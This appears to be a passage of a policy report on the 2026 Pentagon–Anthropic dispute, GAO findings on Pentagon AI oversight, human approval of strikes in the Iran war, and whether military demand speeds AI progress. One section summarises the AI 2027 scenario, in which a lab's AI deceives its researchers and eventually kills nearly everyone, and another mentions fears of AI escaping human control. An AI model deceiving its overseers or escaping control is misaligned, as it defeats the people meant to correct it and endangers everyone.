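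Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential, and Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic hostile. By April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read the newer law more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, even without a bad motive, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. A company that openly refuses to let the Pentagon use its software in a certain way can therefore count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.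 She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law. But Henderson's warning matters for other AI companies. A supplier that insists on a safety limit already risks losing a contract. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could also tell other contractors to keep that supplier's product out of their military work.

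The two rulings can coexist. Lin set aside the broader measures, including the order that contractors end even unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit left in place Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that exclusion as covering the department's systems whether the Pentagon or a contractor installs the model.

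On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. This forecast is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

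The dispute gives only partial support to the view that military rivalry overrides caution. War did weaken one check. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, saying it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". But Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so he did not urgently need Claude. If Lin is right about the motive, the dispute was more about who gives orders than about responding to China.

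Competition between AI companies also weakened the limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival, but the episode fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

### Who should decide what the military may do

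The administration's main argument, made by Trump and Hegseth, is that the American people and their elected commander-in-chief should decide how the armed forces fight, not unelected technology executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a narrower version of this argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company supplying technology that missions depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

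Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The government's lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

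This is a strong argument for buying AI from another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could switch. Lin wrote that it is free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The argument also leaves out the supplier's knowledge of its own models. Amodei said that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military operations.

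The argument also assumes that elected lawmakers have already decided what is lawful, but they often haven't for new uses of AI. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. For example, without asking a judge, agencies have bought commercial records of where people's phones have been. Analysts working by hand could follow only a few people in such data, but AI could profile everyone in it.

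The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the two limits would have restricted it little in practice. But a contract might also have bound the next defence secretary, which a statement of intent doesn't do.

### An oversight programme short of staff

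Inside the Pentagon, a programme called Responsible AI is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and appointing people to lead the work in each service. In October 2026 GAO published an audit of the programme. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises the main findings:

- The division that runs the programme had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon had authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, in 2023.
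- The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 lines of effort by April 2026.
- The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has met since, but still has no charter, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other services while it set up its own oversight.

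The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memorandum, so his orders did not cause the lapse. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The lapse looks like the result of an understaffed organisation putting new tools first rather than a deliberate attack on oversight, though the effect on anyone relying on the programme may be much the same.

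Later decisions made recovery harder. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office restructured. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, but now reports to Michael, whom Hegseth also told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. Michael is therefore responsible for speeding up AI, waiving rules that slow it down, and overseeing the office that is supposed to make it safe.

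GAO also asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, out of 378 the department had reported. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of the requirements for their system matched Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. A Marine Corps respondent said the programme's tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous systems probably run. Ten examples can't show how common these gaps are across the department.

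The empty posts matter less than they would in a testing office, because the division seems to have offered advice and tools without holding a veto. Officials described its task as speeding up adoption by building trust, through testing and monitoring, while simplifying rules. The vacancies therefore weakened support for the Pentagon's checks more than they removed anyone who could say no.

Hegseth's memorandum may do more lasting damage. Besides ordering the removal of "blockers" such as testing rules, he redefined Responsible AI to include using models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. One legal criticism is that governance, once a baseline for every project, has become an exception that officials negotiate. The "any lawful use" rule also moves the job of managing risks from the supplier to the government, which needs staff who can work out what a waived test would have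 caught. But retirements, buyouts and job cuts have left the Pentagon with fewer contracting staff.

*The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, by Abou-Elias and Hartung, adds that the memorandum contains no detailed guidance on obeying the laws of war or leaving time for congressional oversight. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since those laws apply whether or not the memorandum mentions them. The Pentagon also accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, and GAO's earlier ones on AI collaboration and staffing were still open in May.

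### Human approval in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks and Israel struck thousands more, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

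That peak averages one target every 86 seconds. As in Gaza, the pace alone can't show whether human approval was a serious check. If each review took half an hour, 21 officers on duty at all times could have checked 1,000 targets in a day. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war. The military has not published how many people reviewed targets or how often they rejected one.

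Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, as Trump's six-month phase-out allowed. The Pentagon thus seems to have used a model in the opening weeks of the war from a company its leaders had just called a security risk.

One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The deaths are well established, but it is unclear why the school was hit. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

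Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The military, speaking about the war in general, confirmed using advanced AI tools and also said that humans make the final calls, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

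The three suspected causes would mean different things for human approval. If an old record still listed the school as a military building, an officer without any AI could have made the same mistake. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the human check failed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to software. Only the third cause would show that AI had weakened the check. The causes could also have combined, because an officer who approves targets faster has less time to notice an old record. Maven's logs might settle this by showing what the officer saw and for how long, but outsiders cannot see them because of the secrecy Sullivan describes.

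Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, thinks people expect too much of human approval. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn argues that having a person oversee a machine can create a false sense of security and sometimes makes accidents more likely. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the aircraft's computer handles the launch better than they do.

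Carrier launches are only partly comparable to targeting. Crews repeat the same launch thousands of times, and everybody on deck sees a failure. Software that identifies a building depends on information that may be years old, and the people who approve the strike may never learn that they were wrong. Independent checks are more useful in targeting, provided that the person checking has time and a separate source of information.

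American policy keeps responsibility with people. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel. That rule appears to have remained written policy through the war, but nobody outside the military can say how well it worked.

### The rules that remain

The clearest rule covers nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Hegseth's board can't waive it because Congress wrote it, but it is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

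Human control over nuclear launch has held, but nobody seems to have tried to remove it. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader wants to hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that China's system reserves the decision for the Communist Party's leader. Human control may still weaken if leaders have less time to decide. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to adjust their flight, could cut that to less than ten. A president would still make the decision, but with much less chance to find out whether the warning was false.

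Other autonomous weapons come under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Scharre says, this wording does not require a human to approve every attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon starts to develop them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but can't waive the legal review.

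Kahn still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as American policy in November 2025. Hegseth did not mention the directive in his January memorandum, but he told his AI chief to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. That could eventually affect how officials apply the directive or lead them to rewrite it again.

The directive has two weaknesses as a check. It covers weapons, so it mostly excludes decision-support software such as Maven. It is also Pentagon policy rather than law, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote. A law passed in 2023 requires only that the Pentagon notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a change. Under an "any lawful use" contract, therefore, the Pentagon is a customer that can rewrite some of the main limits on autonomous weapons.

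A statute works only if somebody enforces it. Before the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under the older supply-chain law, it had to consult its own experts, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California enforced these requirements, finding nothing in the record about any milder measures that officials had considered. The government conceded procedural errors. The D.C. Circuit, ruling under the other law, thought judges owed the Pentagon more deference on national security.

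Courts also can act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic had the money for lawyers and could point to contracts it had lost. The rules on secrecy and combat make it much harder for a family in Minab to get an American court to examine how Maven was used.

Congress is better placed than the courts to check military AI, because it can pass new laws, withhold money and demand classified answers. It has used these powers only modestly. The defence act for 2025 requires regular reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a Senate committee's request led to the GAO audit. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations.

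Congress could also write Anthropic's two limits into law. The administration could then no longer object that an unelected company had set them, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching suppliers.

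## Whether military demand speeds up AI capability or only its use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how to use existing models, and Ukraine's drone makers mostly adapted kinds of software that civilian researchers had invented. Both are cases of deployment. Military rivalry would speed up capability growth only if armies or worried governments gave AI developers something they would otherwise lack, such as money, electricity, data or freedom from rules.

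### The Pentagon's money and the industry's

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or $800 million in all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up what five technology companies could spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is $828 billion, so the sum is:

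$0.8 billion ÷ $828 billion ≈ 0.001, or about a tenth of 1 per cent.

At that rate, the five companies spend the full value of the contracts every eight and a half hours. The comparison is rough, because the $800 million is a ceiling and much of the $828 billion pays for computers that serve customers instead of training new models. But even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went on developing models, the contracts would be worth less than 1 per cent of that amount.

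The contracts are also small compared with the labs' sales. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, $200 million is a little more than one day's revenue. The contract was a larger share of revenue when Anthropic signed it. If the Pentagon had paid the full amount over one year, it would have added $50 million a quarter, or between 3 and 4 per cent of what Anthropic was then earning.

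The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier in early 2026, but the company's revenue still grew twelvefold over the year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), it has since committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but it didn't need military money to pay for bigger models.

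### What the defence budget buys

The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 supports Scharre's estimate that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy out of $1.01 trillion, or 1.3 per cent. Aerial, maritime and underwater systems made up more than $11.8 billion of that, which left less than $1.6 billion for everything else. Most of what the Pentagon counted as AI spending was therefore for vehicles, and making drones better doesn't improve language models.

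The request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is much larger. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, which had received $225.9 million the year before. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reports that the Pentagon also wants $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centres.

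| Pentagon money | Amount | Compared with the five companies' $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the four contracts of July 2025 | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| AI and autonomy, requested for 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.6% |
| AI Arsenal, requested for 2027 | $29.5 billion | 3.6% |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, requested for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 6.6% |

The AI Arsenal is the best evidence that the Pentagon could become more than a customer. The funding requested for it is about a third of what SpaceX may spend in 2026, and is probably enough to train large models. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) criticises the Pentagon's practice of buying AI chips in scattered, unconnected clusters, and proposes computing centres that the government would own. These would include a "strategic training core", centres beside the military's regional commands, and small units that can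 travel with troops. The last two are for running models. To train one, the Pentagon would still need researchers, and it already has too few people to test the models it buys.

Congress also has to provide the money. Vincent notes that $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request depends on a separate budget bill. The $350 billion includes $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, most of it for the drone group and AI computing. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July leading Republicans on the spending committees had called such a bill unrealistic. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular budget, but $9.4 billion of this is for missile defence. Even if the rest all went to technology and autonomy, it would cover less than 60 per cent of the $102.5 billion.

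War can also take money away from AI. Lackey, whose employer sells AI planning software to the military and wants Congress to buy more of it, points out that commands usually pay for such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance. The war with Iran drained those accounts. Trump ordered faster adoption of AI in June, but the $87.6 billion in emergency funds he requested from Congress later that month included no dedicated money for the software. The number of Maven users still doubled in 2026, so the shortage did not stop a program the Pentagon already had, though it may have hurt newer products more.

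Private investors have put more money into defence companies than the Pentagon has into AI contracts. The Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026) puts private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion. Venture-backed defence startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October, more than double the total for 2024. Bego cites a report from August 2025 for these figures, so the $48 billion may not be a full year's total. Much of the defence money went to drone makers. Large technology companies spent over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

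In Hegseth's January memorandum, the Department of War plans to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI through partnerships with companies. Hegseth also describes the military race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". On that account, commercial progress causes the military race, and the Pentagon is trying to keep up with the companies.

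Bego notes that during the Cold War, military contracts paid for many of Silicon Valley's early technologies, including semiconductors and the internet. A guest on an 80,000 Hours podcast called AI the first technology this important to national security that the government "really had very little to do with". That fits the large models of the 2020s, but it is too strong for AI's history as a whole, since American military agencies funded a good deal of early AI research.

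### Rules, electricity and credit

A government can speed up AI development without buying anything, and the method politicians talk about most is lighter regulation. The Biden order that Trump cancelled required companies to report safety information but let them train models without permission. Cancelling it therefore probably saved them very little time, though it spared them some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment. Trump may also have prevented stricter rules that would have slowed developers down, but nobody can measure that effect because the rules never existed.

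Help with electricity and data centres could matter more, because the largest companies seem to be short of places to put their chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, puts their combined spending at $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. But Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. That cut is more than six times the value of the Pentagon's four AI contracts.

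In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to approve large data centres faster and to offer federal land for them. If this brings a power plant or data centre into service a year early, a lab could train a larger model a year earlier. The effect in 2026 was probably small, since such projects take years to plan and build and companies had started many of them before the order. The link to military rivalry is also weak, because Trump also wants more energy production for economic reasons, and local governments compete for data centres to gain taxes and jobs.

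The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can also lend up to $200 billion to companies in technologies and supply chains that matter for defence, and the 2027 request includes $20 billion to support this lending. Another $1 billion would start a fund that could invest in AI hardware, among many other things. These sums could eventually help chip suppliers, but the same request sets aside $48.7 billion for critical minerals, which suggests that AI developers are not the main concern.

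Credit could become more important if private money became scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026 four of the five big spenders paid more for buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in, and that on 30 October fears about this spending helped cut the value of large technology companies by more than $1 trillion. Bego thinks that treating AI as a matter of national security could keep spending high for longer, because governments would feel pressure to rescue the market. Such a rescue, which has not happened so far, would be a clear case of rivalry speeding up capability growth, or at least stopping it from slowing. Bego also describes the opposite possibility, in which a fall in the market shifts competition from the most expensive models to cheaper ones that more countries can use.

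### The Genesis Mission and the race in AI 2027

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme closest to a national AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put it under the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories and builds the country's nuclear warheads. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in an American Science and Security Platform, where researchers can train AI models for science and use AI agents to test ideas. Hegseth mentioned the programme in only one sentence of the January memorandum, promising that the Pentagon would support and use the platform.

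The mission mainly applies AI to science. It could still improve general models indirectly, for example if it led to better chips or if companies trained models on the laboratories' data. Experimental results are useful for training because they show whether a prediction was right. But a new chip takes years to reach production, and the mission does not seem to have sped up the development of any leading general model. It is much less ambitious than the Manhattan Project, which the congressional commission had wanted to imitate.

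*AI 2027* describes much deeper government involvement. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its best AI researchers together and builds a huge, heavily guarded data centre beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and the American lab tightens its security with government help. When the lab's researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, officials who fear losing to China have to decide whether to let the lab continue. In one of the two endings they do, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

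Apart from the early Pentagon contracts, events in 2026 matched little of this. Private companies built that year's models in both countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still develop their models separately, and the American government has not taken over a lab or combined several labs' computers.

In the scenario, AI improves so quickly mainly because the labs use it for their own research, as the AI Futures Project explains in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A lab needs enough computers to do this, but it doesn't need military customers. The Pentagon's contracts are therefore weak evidence for the group's forecast of capability growth.

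In *AI 2027*, rivalry adds a reason not to stop development. This may be its most important effect on capability growth outside fiction too, though it wouldn't appear in any budget. In September 2026, Trump and Xi rebuffed calls from the American technology sector to slow development. If each refused for fear that the other would continue, rivalry kept models improving faster than they would have under an agreement. It is uncertain whether either government would have slowed its companies without a rival. The labs also compete for customers, and in Gan's model commercial rivalry alone produces a dangerous rush.

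### How rivalry slows models down

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to avoid helping the Chinese military. Rivalry therefore slows capability growth in at least one of the two countries. The controls had a large gap, because Chinese labs could rent American chips in data centres outside China. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

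It is too early to see the results. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. In three years it would release at most three major models instead of about six. Its progress might not halve, because each model could be a bigger improvement than the last, but the effect would still be much larger than any shown for the Pentagon's contracts. Moonshot may also find other chips, or have a reason to exaggerate the damage while governments are still arguing over the rules.

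The effect on the best models in the world is harder to predict, because American companies make them. When chips are scarce, those that China can't buy may go to American labs and speed up their work. A larger American lead could also give the labs more time for safety work, as the race model predicts, but only if they choose to use it that way. The policy also keeps changing. The United States eased some controls around the May summit, then tightened the rule on remote access six months later.

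Secrecy slows research by stopping people from building on each other's work. American and British physicists published much less about uranium once their governments took the atomic bomb seriously. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so it is hard to tell how much of their secrecy comes from military rivalry. So far, this secrecy has not held competitors back for long, as DeepSeek showed by quickly releasing a rival to OpenAI's o1.

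A government that fears what a model could do in an enemy's hands may also restrict its own companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

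Of the measures described here, only the limits in the SAFE AI draft aim directly at the speed of improvement. If a regulator blocks a model's release, the lab might still use the model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project expects the acceleration to come from this kind of internal use, so a rule on release could hold back civilian deployment while the best models kept improving in private. A security agency could also still get a model before everyone else, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Mythos.

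Some lawmakers support such laws because they worry about accidents, crime or AI systems that escape human control, and they would want tests even without rivalry with China. But the ability to break into computer networks makes a model both useful and alarming to a defence ministry. The more useful general models become as weapons, the more reason governments have to control who gets them.

### What military use teaches a model

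Armies could also speed up AI by supplying data and experience that nobody else has. In his memorandum, Hegseth lists operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work among the United States' main strengths in AI, and says that no other military can replicate it.

For narrow systems such as Ukraine's drone software, this feedback clearly works. If a drone misses, its camera often shows why, and the company can correct the software. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *AI and International Security* that deep learning can solve almost any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. This would explain the progress in drone software, since people can measure whether a drone hits a truck.

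Much military work gives no such clear result. A commander may not find out for months whether a plan was good, and the enemy's mistakes may have decided the battle. Sullivan's point about failed strikes applies to training as well as to accountability, because developers can't teach a model to do better if analysts can't return to the site and establish who was there.

Military data can also be wrong because of how people collect it. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The KGB judged its officers partly by how much information they sent in, so the officers filled the system with bogus reports. The developers also had no real American nuclear attack to learn from, and more data would not have solved either problem.

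General models learn mostly from text, code, images and tasks with checkable answers, and companies can get far more of these from civilian sources than from military ones. In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day. People typed about 57 million prompts into the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in roughly its first five months, fewer than ChatGPT would receive in one day by that estimate. These prompts also seem to be mostly for office work, which millions of civilians do with AI too.

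Secrecy makes it harder for even this small amount of data to reach the developers. The January memorandum directs the Pentagon's AI office to release data to more people, but only to those with a security clearance and a valid reason to use it. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could hardly have learned much about the model's mistakes in combat. Military users might tell a supplier in general terms what they need, as any large customer can, but that is much less useful for training than a record of each success and failure.

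Hacking may be an exception. A model's attempt to break into a computer clearly succeeds or fails, and an intelligence agency has rare knowledge of how adversaries defend their networks. Skills learned this way could carry over to ordinary programming. But companies can build practice networks and let a model attack them thousands of times without an agency's help, so it is unclear whether an agency would teach a company much or mostly learn from the company's model.

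Pruet and colleagues think the boundary between narrow and general systems is already blurring, as general models take over tasks that once needed specialised software. If a drone used a version of a general model, video from its attacks could help to train that model, and the improvement might carry over to warehouse robots. The Pentagon's planned training core could allow such training on secret data. But the resulting model would probably be secret too, in which case the military would have a better model while civilian ones stayed the same.

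For now, most of the improvement flows from general models into military systems, not the reverse. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compares a force that can't absorb it to someone sitting at a feast with a jaw wired shut. A better model would do little for an army that can't yet use the ones it has.

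### What each side would have to show

People who think that rivalry speeds up capability growth need an example of a model that arrived earlier, or used more computing power, because a government feared a rival. A contract to use an existing model isn't enough. Examples that would count include a large training run that the Pentagon paid for, a data centre that opened ahead of schedule because officials gave it priority for national security, and evidence that a lab shortened its safety testing because of China and not another American company. The claim that governments would have slowed AI down if they had no rival is the hardest to prove, but may be the most important. Records of what leaders said in private could support it.

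The ratio of $0.8 billion to $828 billion supports the view that rivalry only affects deployment, but doesn't prove it. Investors might be spending partly because they expect governments to protect the industry, in which case rivalry would be influencing private money too. To rule this out, proponents of that view would have to show that commercial demand explains the spending, for example by finding that companies without military customers or government favour invest just as heavily. Anthropic comes close to being such a company, though it is only one case and has worked with intelligence agencies.

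The sceptics' case also depends on what would happen if private money ran short. If companies cut their spending after a market crash and governments let them, that would be good evidence that commerce had driven capability growth. But if governments stepped in to keep the data centres going because China was still building its own, the Pentagon's small share of the spending in 2026 would be a poor guide to how much rivalry mattered.
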